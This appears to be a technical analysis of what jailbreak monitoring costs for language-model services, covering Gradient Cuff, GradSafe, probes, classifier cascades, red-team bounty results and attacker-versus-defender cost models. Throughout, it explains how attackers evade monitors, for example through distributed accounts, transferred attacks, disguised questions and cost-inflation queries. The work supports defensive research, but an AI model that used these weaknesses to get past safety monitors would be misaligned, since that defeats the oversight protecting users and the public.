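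A service can recognise an attack from its queries only if it can see the relevant history. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests across accounts as they arrive, adding little delay except for about the slowest 1% of requests. But grouping requests doesn't identify who sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers a case where one coalition sharing its answers would send the same stream of requests as several independent users. A monitor that sees only the stream can't tell which of the two sent it.

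Some organizations can obtain very large numbers of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or about 670 per account. They were collecting answers to train their own models, not estimating gradients, but they used nearly four times as many accounts as any attack lost in the 2019 tests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data collected this way by around 90% to 99%.

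### Attacks prepared elsewhere

An attacker who develops an input on a similar open model may need only one query to the target, so a stateful detector has no related queries to compare. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combine their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models. This reduced the success rates of two untargeted attacks prepared elsewhere from 74% to 14% and from 59% to 16%. These reduced rates are about the same as the new classifier's 14.6% error rate on ordinary images, which is nearly double the original classifier's 7.8%.

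## How much monitoring is practical at scale?

A check like Gradient Cuff, which samples up to 110 responses to test one prompt, requires more computation, makes the user wait longer, and occupies memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) while it runs. Generating the responses in parallel shortens the wait but takes more memory and leaves the total computation almost unchanged.

### Why 110 responses don't take 110 times as long

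To produce one token, a GPU reads all of the model's weights from its memory and uses each weight in about two arithmetic operations. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. If the GPU works on ten responses at once, it can use each weight for all ten before it reads the next, so ten tokens take little longer than one. This is called batching, and larger batches save more time per token until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

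Hu and colleagues timed one prompt ten times on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Without the defense, a response took 0.42 seconds. The first step of the check, which generates ten responses, took 0.97 seconds, or 2.3 times as long. Generating all 110 responses in a single batch took about 4.7 seconds, or 11.2 times as long. A monitor can't run all 110 in one batch and also skip the last 100 when they aren't needed, because whether they are needed depends on the results of the first ten.

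The check also raised peak memory use on Vicuna-7B from 26.1 to 42.4 gigabytes. Most of the increase probably comes from intermediate results, since the model stores 262,144 numbers for every token of every response in progress.

The factor of 11.2 applies to an otherwise idle GPU. A busy service already fills its batches with requests from many users, so 110 extra responses displace about 110 responses to other users. For such a service, computation is a better measure of the overhead than delay.

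The 110 responses start from only 11 different inputs, the original prompt and ten shifted copies, so the model needs to process 11 prompts instead of 110. It still has to generate every response separately.

### A much slower result in 2026

Zhang, Hu and colleagues timed Gradient Cuff on four models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it added 39.76 seconds to a response that took 0.86 seconds without a defense.

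| Model | Response without a defense | Delay added by Gradient Cuff | Ratio | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.86 s | 39.76 s | 46 | 1.8 GB |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.20 s | 40.58 s | 13 | 2.8 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.29 s | 80.70 s | 15 | 1.7 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.50 s | 73.69 s | 8 | 1.4 GB |

The ratio for Llama-3 is high mainly because its undefended responses were short. The timings appear alongside the results for jailbreak prompts, most of which Llama-3 refuses, and a refusal may be only a sentence long. A batch also lasts as long as its longest response, so one full answer among nine short refusals determines the time for all ten. On the other three models the ratio is between 8 and 15, near the 11.2 that Hu and colleagues found.

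The later test probably used smaller batches too. Vicuna-13B stores 409,600 numbers per token, or about 0.8 megabytes at two bytes each, so 2.8 gigabytes holds roughly 3,400 tokens. A batch of 110 would leave about 31 tokens for each prompt and response combined, which is too few for most jailbreaks, but batches of about ten would fit.

Small batches would also explain the 40 seconds. The RTX A6000 GPUs in this test read memory at 768 gigabytes per second, so reading Llama-3-8B's 16 gigabytes of weights takes 21 milliseconds at each generation step. Eleven consecutive batches, each reaching the 128-token limit in Gradient Cuff's released code, would take at least 29 seconds. The A800 that Hu and colleagues used reads memory more than twice as fast. This explains some of the difference in seconds but not the difference in ratios, because each team timed the undefended model on its own hardware.

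Gradient Cuff blocked 92% of the attacks on Llama-3, and its early exit should have rejected many of them after the first ten responses. The average time of nearly 40 seconds suggests that the test generated all 110 responses anyway, or that the responses were longer than 128 tokens.

Wang and colleagues also found that Gradient Cuff was one of the slowest of the 13 detector versions they tested on H800 GPUs, though it added close to zero memory use. Most of the others added no more than half a second of delay. Some detectors that check the prompt first had a negative delay, because rejecting a prompt saves the time the model would have spent answering it.

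### Exact gradients for a defender who owns the weights

A company that runs its own model can calculate exact gradients with automatic differentiation. For a neural network, this takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, whether the gradient covers 4,096 embedding coordinates or 8 billion weights.

As the first section explained, this doesn't work for the refusal loss because that loss depends on sampled text and a search for refusal phrases. Hu and colleagues add that a service might judge refusals with an outside tool it can't inspect.

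There is a way around the sampling. A sampled response has no slope, but its probability does. If h(y) is 1 when response y is not a refusal and 0 when it is, the gradient of the refusal loss at prompt x is the average over sampled responses of

h(y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y. Researchers in reinforcement learning use this formula routinely, under the name REINFORCE. It needs no shifted prompts and no smoothing parameter μ, and its average is the true gradient. To reduce the variance, they usually subtract the average of h from each h(y).

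However, the formula gives an estimate of zero when the model answers all ten times, because every h(y) then equals the average. The model answers all ten times for many of the jailbreaks with the highest Gradient Cuff scores, so a better estimate of the gradient would miss them. A defender who wants to use exact gradients therefore needs a different function.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses as its loss the negative log probability that the model starts its answer with "Sure", which can be calculated without sampling. It takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights instead of the prompt, on the theory that agreeing to a harmful request would require changing the weights that safety training shaped.

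To find those weights, they divide the weight matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model into about 2.5 million rows and columns and compare the gradients for two harmful and two harmless example prompts. They keep about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns, where the harmful prompts give similar gradients and the harmless prompts give different ones. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients in those rows and columns and the gradients of the harmful examples.

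On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe caught 67% of the harmful prompts, and 75% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard, a classifier trained on about 10,000 examples, caught 40% with about the same precision. GradSafe depends on the model's safety training. On a second test set, its average precision was 0.94 with the chat version of Llama-2 and 0.57 with the version that had no safety training, where random guessing would give 0.44.

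### Comparing the alternatives

Two further methods avoid sampling whole responses to shifted prompts. Token Highlighter calculates the gradient of a similar loss for each token of the prompt, then weakens the tokens with the largest gradients before the model answers. SelfGrader, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, has the model grade a prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how harmless. It uses the probabilities of the possible grades at the first output token to calculate an average grade for each question, then combines the two averages. The model doesn't need to generate any text beyond that token.

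The table shows their results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The shares of attacks are averages over six kinds of jailbreak, and the shares of harmless prompts over four test sets.

| Method | Main computation | Added delay | Added memory | Attacks let through | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Up to 110 responses | 39.76 s | 1.8 GB | 7.7% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | One exact gradient | 3.23 s | 50.6 GB | 62.9% | 0.9% |
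| Token Highlighter | Exact gradients for the prompt's tokens | 27.78 s | 29.3 GB | 7.6% | 99.2% |
| SelfGrader | Two graded readings of the prompt | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | A separate 7-billion-parameter model | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB | 70.1% | 1.4% |

GradSafe is much faster than Gradient Cuff but uses 28 times as much extra memory. A gradient with respect to the weights has one number per weight, so it is as large as the model, and the backward pass also needs stored results from every layer. GradSafe ran out of memory on the other three models. It also let through most attacks, and Wang and colleagues found that it let through nearly the same share, an average of 64%, over nine kinds of attack. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more harmless prompts.

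Token Highlighter's false positive rate looks like a measurement problem. The method was recorded as blocking 99.2% of harmless prompts on each of the four models, yet it let through every attack on Qwen3.5-9B, which is hard to explain. Token Highlighter changes the prompt instead of accepting or rejecting it, so the test may have counted its rejections in a misleading way.

SelfGrader does best in the table, but its developers ran the comparison. It depends heavily on graded examples in its instructions, and without them it let through 70% of the attacks. On Vicuna-13B, where it could use only the grades 0 to 9, it let through 18.5% on average and 55% of the jailbreaks collected online. In a separate test with three adaptive attacks on Llama-3, it let through 8.3%, compared with 3.7% for Gradient Cuff.

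The figures in the memory column can be misleading for a large service. Llama Guard needs 22 gigabytes because it is a second model, but one copy can check requests for many users. Gradient Cuff and GradSafe store separate intermediate results for each prompt, so their memory use grows with the number of prompts they process at once.

A linear probe needs less compute than any method in the table. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model has already calculated the activations, so the only extra computation is the weighted sum.

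*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation a probe needs on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe's weights take up less than a megabyte.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe whose threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one three times that size, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. These results aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the attacks were different and the probe used the model's response as well as the prompt.

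### How production monitoring became cheap

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules, or constitution, about what a chatbot may help with. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

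That version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Some harmful answers look innocent unless read alongside the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. The new classifier caught more attacks but used 50% more compute, which they then reduced in two stages.

| System | Share sent to the larger classifier | Relative computation | Requests refused |
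|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No second stage | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | No second stage | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last two systems are cascades. The first stage only selects exchanges for a closer look, so wrongly flagging a harmless request uses some computation but doesn't annoy anybody. The first stage's threshold can therefore be low.

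The cost of a cascade is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages on one request, and e is the escalation share. Suppose the larger classifier costs 1 unit. The small one costs about a third as much, so with e = 10% the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. A probe costs almost nothing, so with e = 5.5% the total is 0.055. That is 7.9 times lower, and they report a reduction of about 8 times.

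Going from the single classifier to the first cascade reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. A newer version of the larger classifier reduced the cost by a factor of 3 by itself, partly because it was run more efficiently.

The probe has to score an exchange before it is complete, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges began identically and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half for the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can score the beginning as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual word doesn't trigger an escalation.

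When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the larger classifier's (45%). The two make different mistakes, so the combination detects more attacks than either alone. The checks run while the model writes, so the user can see the first words before the response is complete.

In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system escalated 5.5% of requests to its second stage and flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it examined. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals from the first version's 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table for a later system of the same design.

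Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a small model, because the larger classifier needs the same amount of computation whichever model it protects.

Anthropic also says that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. This is more plausible when the model's weights are secret, since fully informed attackers easily evaded HiddenDetect.

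OpenAI uses a similar cascade for biology, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its design but not its cost. The cascade's first stage is a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about biology. The share it escalates can't fall much below the share of users who ask about biology, most of whom are presumably students and researchers. A first stage that looks for signs of an attack can escalate fewer of these users' conversations.

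### Putting a gradient check in the second stage

The same formula shows whether a cascade could make Gradient Cuff affordable. Take one ordinary response as the unit of cost and suppose that the first stage is free. With 110 full-length responses in the second stage, an escalation share of 10% adds 11 responses to the average request. Keeping the added cost to 1% requires

e = 0.01/110

or about 1 request in 11,000. The probe in Anthropic's system escalates 600 times as many.

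Stopping responses early greatly reduces the computation needed for monitoring, and it is practical because a refusal usually shows in the first few words. Suppose an ordinary request has a 100-token prompt and a 500-token response, and that reading a token takes as much computation as writing one. If the monitor reads each of the 11 prompts once and stops all 110 responses after 20 tokens, it processes 11 × 100 + 110 × 20 = 3,300 tokens. The ordinary request uses 600, so the check takes 5.5 times as much computation.

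| Second stage | Cost in ordinary responses | Largest e for 1% added cost | Added responses per request at e = 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 full-length responses | 110 | 1 in 11,000 | 6.1 |
| 110 responses of 128 tokens | 25 | 1 in 2,500 | 1.4 |
| 110 responses of 20 tokens | 5.5 | 1 in 550 | 0.30 |
| First step only, ten responses of 20 tokens | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | 0.03 |
| One exact gradient | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | 0.03 |

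Even with 20-token responses, running the check on the share of traffic that the probe escalates would increase computation by 30%, more than the first Constitutional Classifiers did. The check would need longer responses for models that reason at length before answering.

Long prompts remove most of the savings in compute. With a 10,000-token prompt, such as a document or the history of an agent's work, the check takes about as much compute as 11 ordinary requests, even if the responses are short. Services often save the intermediate results for the earlier part of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it again. A monitor can't reuse these results for the shifted copies, because shifting every token changes all of them.

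The early exit in Gradient Cuff saves very little here because it applies to prompts that the model mostly refuses. Nearly all escalated requests are harmless and go on to the second step. If 99% do, the average is 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109 responses per request.

Accepting clearly stable prompts early would save more responses. LLaMA-2's threshold corresponds to a typical change of 0.42 in the refusal rate, and the square of 0.42 is 0.176. A change between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. So if a prompt is at the threshold and the model never refuses the original, it must refuse the shifted copies at least 17.6% of the time on average. The chance of seeing no refusals in 20 responses, each to a different shifted copy, is then at most 0.824²⁰, or 2%. A monitor could therefore accept a prompt with no refusals after 30 responses instead of 110. With Vicuna's threshold of 0.13, the same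 level of confidence would take about 230 shifted responses, so stopping early would save nothing.

Escalating fewer requests lowers detection, because the second stage cannot catch attacks that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second detects 80% of those, the cascade detects 76%. To escalate only 1 request in 11,000, the first stage would have to make fewer false alarms than Anthropic's complete system, which flags 1 in 2,000. Gradient Cuff would add little to a first stage that accurate. Even if a service ran the full check only on requests it was about to refuse, at a rate of 1 in 2,000, computation would rise by 5.5%.

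A check that needs a lot of compute is more practical during training, when the amount doesn't grow with traffic. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe partly on scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the one in the second stage. A developer could similarly train a probe to predict Gradient Cuff's score. Checking 100,000 training prompts would take up to 11 million responses, but the probe could then score every request with almost no extra compute. The probe would also learn the score's errors, including false alarms on prompts that the model occasionally refuses.

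## Who bears the higher cost, attacker or defender?

A large service probably spends more in a month on monitoring and false alarms than one attacker spends on finding a working attack. But which side spends more depends on the service's traffic, the hours of skilled work an attack takes, and how often the attacker can reuse it. The price of a query matters much less, unless the monitor makes many queries for each request.

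### The defender's bill

The defender's cost over a month is

requests × (extra computation per request + false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a month, each with a 100-token prompt and a 500-token response. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, both companies charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their strongest generally available models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, one request costs $0.0208, and the month's traffic brings in $20.8 million. The prices include the companies' profit, so they overstate what computation costs the defender.

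If a cascade adds 1% to computation, monitoring costs $208,000 a month. A full Gradient Cuff check takes about 5.5 times as much computation as the request itself, even with responses cut to 20 tokens, so checking all the traffic would cost $114 million a month.

False alarms are harder to price. Suppose each one wastes a minute of somebody's time, at $30 an hour, so it costs $0.50.

| Monitor | Rate | False alarms per billion harmless requests | Cost at $0.50 each |
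|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff on LLaMA-2 | 2.2% | 22 million | $11 million |
| Gradient Cuff on Vicuna | 3.4% | 34 million | $17 million |
| Anthropic's probe, then a larger classifier | 0.05% | Up to about 500,000 | Up to about $250,000 |

The rates measure slightly different things. The 0.05% is the share of all real requests that Anthropic's system flagged in its December 2025 trial, so it includes any genuine attacks. Gradient Cuff's rate is also uncertain because Hu and colleagues used so few harmless prompts. Within two standard errors, its false alarms could number anywhere from almost none to 52 million on LLaMA-2 and 70 million on Vicuna.

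Most flags are probably still false alarms, because attacks are rare. If one request in a million is an attack, a billion requests contain 1,000 attacks, so at least 99.8% of the 500,000 flags are false alarms. At its measured detection rates, Gradient Cuff would raise about 25,000 false alarms for each attack it caught on LLaMA-2 and 46,000 on Vicuna.

An average rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Anthropic's newer Fable models have much broader safeguards than the system in the trial. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that a retrained classifier later cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. If 1%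 of the hypothetical service's requests were about biology, blocking them all would mean about 10 million blocks a month. An 85% cut would leave 1.5 million, still three times as many as a 0.05% rate produces across all topics.

A service can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When a classifier blocks a Fable request, Anthropic's apps usually send it to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. This helps someone asking about a lab result more than a researcher who needs the stronger model.

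### What the red-team totals measure

The attacker's cost for one working attack is

queries × price per query + accounts × price per account + hours × wage

In Anthropic's bounty program, Cunningham and colleagues offered outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round, for ways around the classifiers. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer.

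| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

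The ranges, which are not in the paper, assume that red-teamers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate. The standard error of a count is then about the square root of the count, or 28% for a count of 13 and 71% for a count of 2. All four ranges include 50,000 to 100,000 queries, so the data don't support a reliable ranking of the systems.

If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, the last would still look at least this much better about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were really as hard to break as the first system, a gap that large would occur about 4.5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of an improvement.

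The rounds also differed in ways that affect the comparison. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards strategies that worked on more questions. The classifiers also protected different models. The query totals include only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This filter removes people who used the free access for other purposes, but it could also remove a careful attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

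The participants searched for prompting strategies rather than estimating gradients, so these figures don't measure how many queries a gradient attack needs, and the totals don't depend on the dimension d or the number of directions P. A gradient attack on an image classifier usually produces one altered image, while each vulnerability here is a method that works on several questions. The totals also combine all participants' queries, including those of people who found nothing, so 198,000 is not the number of queries in one successful search.

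Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the last system, at an average of 114 queries an hour. The one person who broke it reported spending 30 hours, which would be about 3,400 queries at that pace. An attacker of average skill should expect to need roughly 1,736 hours, because they can't know in advance that they will be the one who succeeds. Because there was only one success, the 95% range for that estimate is about 310 to 69,000 hours.

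Better attackers may need much less time than the average participant. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the system with a small classifier followed by a larger one. They needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty may not have attracted many people like them, since the $35,000 maximum is about $20 for each hour that participants spent on the last system.

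### Which quantities change the answer?

In the base case, the defender has a 1% overhead and a 0.05% flag rate, and every flag is a false alarm. The monthly bill is $208,000 + $250,000 = $458,000.

The attacker makes 198,000 queries, which cost $4,100 if the model answers them all. At about 670 queries per account, as in the data-collection campaign that Anthropic described, the attacker needs 296 accounts, which add $3,000 if each costs $10. The attacker's 1,736 hours of labor, at $100 an hour, make up 96% of the $181,000 total.

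| Change from the base case | Defender, per month | Attacker, per working attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | $458,000 | $181,000 |
| A cheaper model, at $2 and $10 per million tokens | $302,000 | $178,000 |
| 100 million requests a month | $46,000 | $181,000 |
| A false alarm costs $5 | $2.7 million | $181,000 |
| Short Gradient Cuff check on every request, 2.2% false alarms | $125 million | Not measured |
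| The attacker needs 30 hours | $458,000 | $3,100 |
| Software replaces the labor | $458,000 | $11,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker's software makes the same number of queries and spends as much on its own model as on the target.

Above about 390 million requests a month, the defender bears the higher cost, because its cost grows with traffic and the attacker's doesn't. Cutting the price per query to a quarter lowers the attacker's total cost by less than 2%, while automating the work lowers it by 94%.

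The hours needed also vary between models and subjects. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. At $100 an hour, those attacks cost about $500 and $17. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. These times are much shorter than the 1,736 hours above, partly because they describe a skilled team's successful attacks rather than the combined effort of everyone who tried.

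Either side can come out ahead even if it spends more than the other. An attacker should give up if a harmful response costs more than it is worth to them. Monitoring is worthwhile for the defender if it prevents more than $458,000 of expected harm a month (less than a twentieth of a cent per request), whatever the attacker spends.

### Why the attacker may have the advantage

The defender has to check every request, so if one request in a million is an attack, the $458,000 bill comes to $458 per attack, even if the monitor catches all of them.

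The attacker also pays for discovery only once. If they use a strategy m times, each harmful response costs

$181,000/m + $0.02

How large m can get depends on how quickly the defender notices and fixes the problem. If the defender has a chance q of noticing any one use, they notice after 1/q uses on average. If the attacker then continues at r uses a day during the t days it takes to deploy a fix,

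m ≈ 1/q + r × t

With q = 1%, 100 uses a day and a fix that takes seven days, m is 800 and each response costs $226. If the fix takes one day, m falls to 200 and the cost per response rises to $903.

If somebody publishes the strategy, other attackers can find it with almost no effort. A draft Anthropic framework for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, which corresponds to the cost of discovery in the cost model. It also scores how many tasks the technique works on (the scope for reuse), how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack (the labor for each use), and how far it takes an attacker beyond their existing tools (the value of the result).

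Attackers can also do much of their preparation on another model. In the base case, this would save at most the $7,100 for queries and accounts, so the main benefit is that the defender can't see the preparation. However, the finished attack may not work on the target. Chen and colleagues measured a 14% success rate for one such attack on an adversarially trained image classifier. At that rate, an attacker would need about seven finished inputs for each success if the results were independent. An open language model also lacks the closed service's classifiers, so a prompt that works on the open model hasn't been tested against them.

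A monitor that makes many queries also lets an attacker run up the defender's costs at little expense. Suppose an attacker sends a 100-token prompt, the service refuses it, and the attacker pays only $0.0008 for the input. If the prompt triggers a full Gradient Cuff check with 110 full-length responses, the defender uses about $2.30 of computation, nearly 2,900 times as much. A million such prompts would cost the attacker $800 and the defender $2.3 million. Cutting the responses to 20 tokens reduces the ratio to about 140. Per-account limits would contain the damage, but a classifier that reads the exchange once avoids most of the problem because it costs less to run than generating the response.

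Even a narrow attack can be expensive for the defender. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users to comply with a government directive. The company said the only evidence it had received concerned a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It also said other available models could do the same. The Decoder reports that the ban lasted two weeks. Two weeks without sales would cost the hypothetical service $9.7 million, as much as 21 months of monitoring and false alarms.

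### Why the defender may have the advantage

A defender who runs the model can read its activations, so a probe can screen every request with almost no extra computation. An outside attacker can't see the probe's score. The service can also compare activity across accounts and over time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable models require 30-day data retention for safety monitoring by default, although some customers are exempt for now. In the reuse formula, a longer history raises q, the chance of noticing each use.

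Safeguards can also make attacks take longer to develop. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The UK government, which runs the institute, says the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. Time is the largest part of the attacker's bill, but several hours at $100 an hour is still under $1,000. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

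The output of a successful jailbreak may also be less useful than the model's normal output, because disguising a question and its answer makes the task harder. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with the first and 32.3% with the second. Guessing would give 25%, so the first disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85%. Attackers can keep looking for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

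The defender controls what a refused request returns and what penalty follows. A service can delay a ban for a random number of queries, as Chen and colleagues suggest, so that the attacker doesn't know which query triggered it. A visible switch to a weaker model helps honest users understand what happened, but it also lets an attacker see that the classifier fired, which is the yes-or-no answer that a label-only search needs.

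Prices can discourage this kind of search. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to refusals by the classifiers for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and the development of advanced language models. It doesn't charge for such refusals in other categories, including cybersecurity.

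At $8 per million input tokens, 198,000 refused prompts would cost $158 if each had 100 tokens and about $15,800 if each had 10,000. The larger amount is small compared with $173,600 of labor, but it is more than the entire $11,000 bill in the automated case. Charging for refusals therefore deters automated attacks more than manual ones. It also makes honest users pay for false alarms, and Anthropic says it charges in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

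Patching is probably the defender's most useful advantage, because a fix can stop the reuse of an attack that was expensive to find. After the 2026 suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that, according to The Decoder, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success and would cost about $2 in queries. The defender would then need to combine the patch with account bans, so that attackers lose accounts when their attempts fail. If the unblocked 1% instead consists of particular prompts that always get through, the attacker has to find one of them.

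The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. In the hypothetical service, raising the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.10% would add $250,000 a month in costs for as long as the stricter setting stayed in place. That is more than the $181,000 the attacker would spend once to find a replacement. Retraining can recover some of the added monthly cost, as it did for biology.
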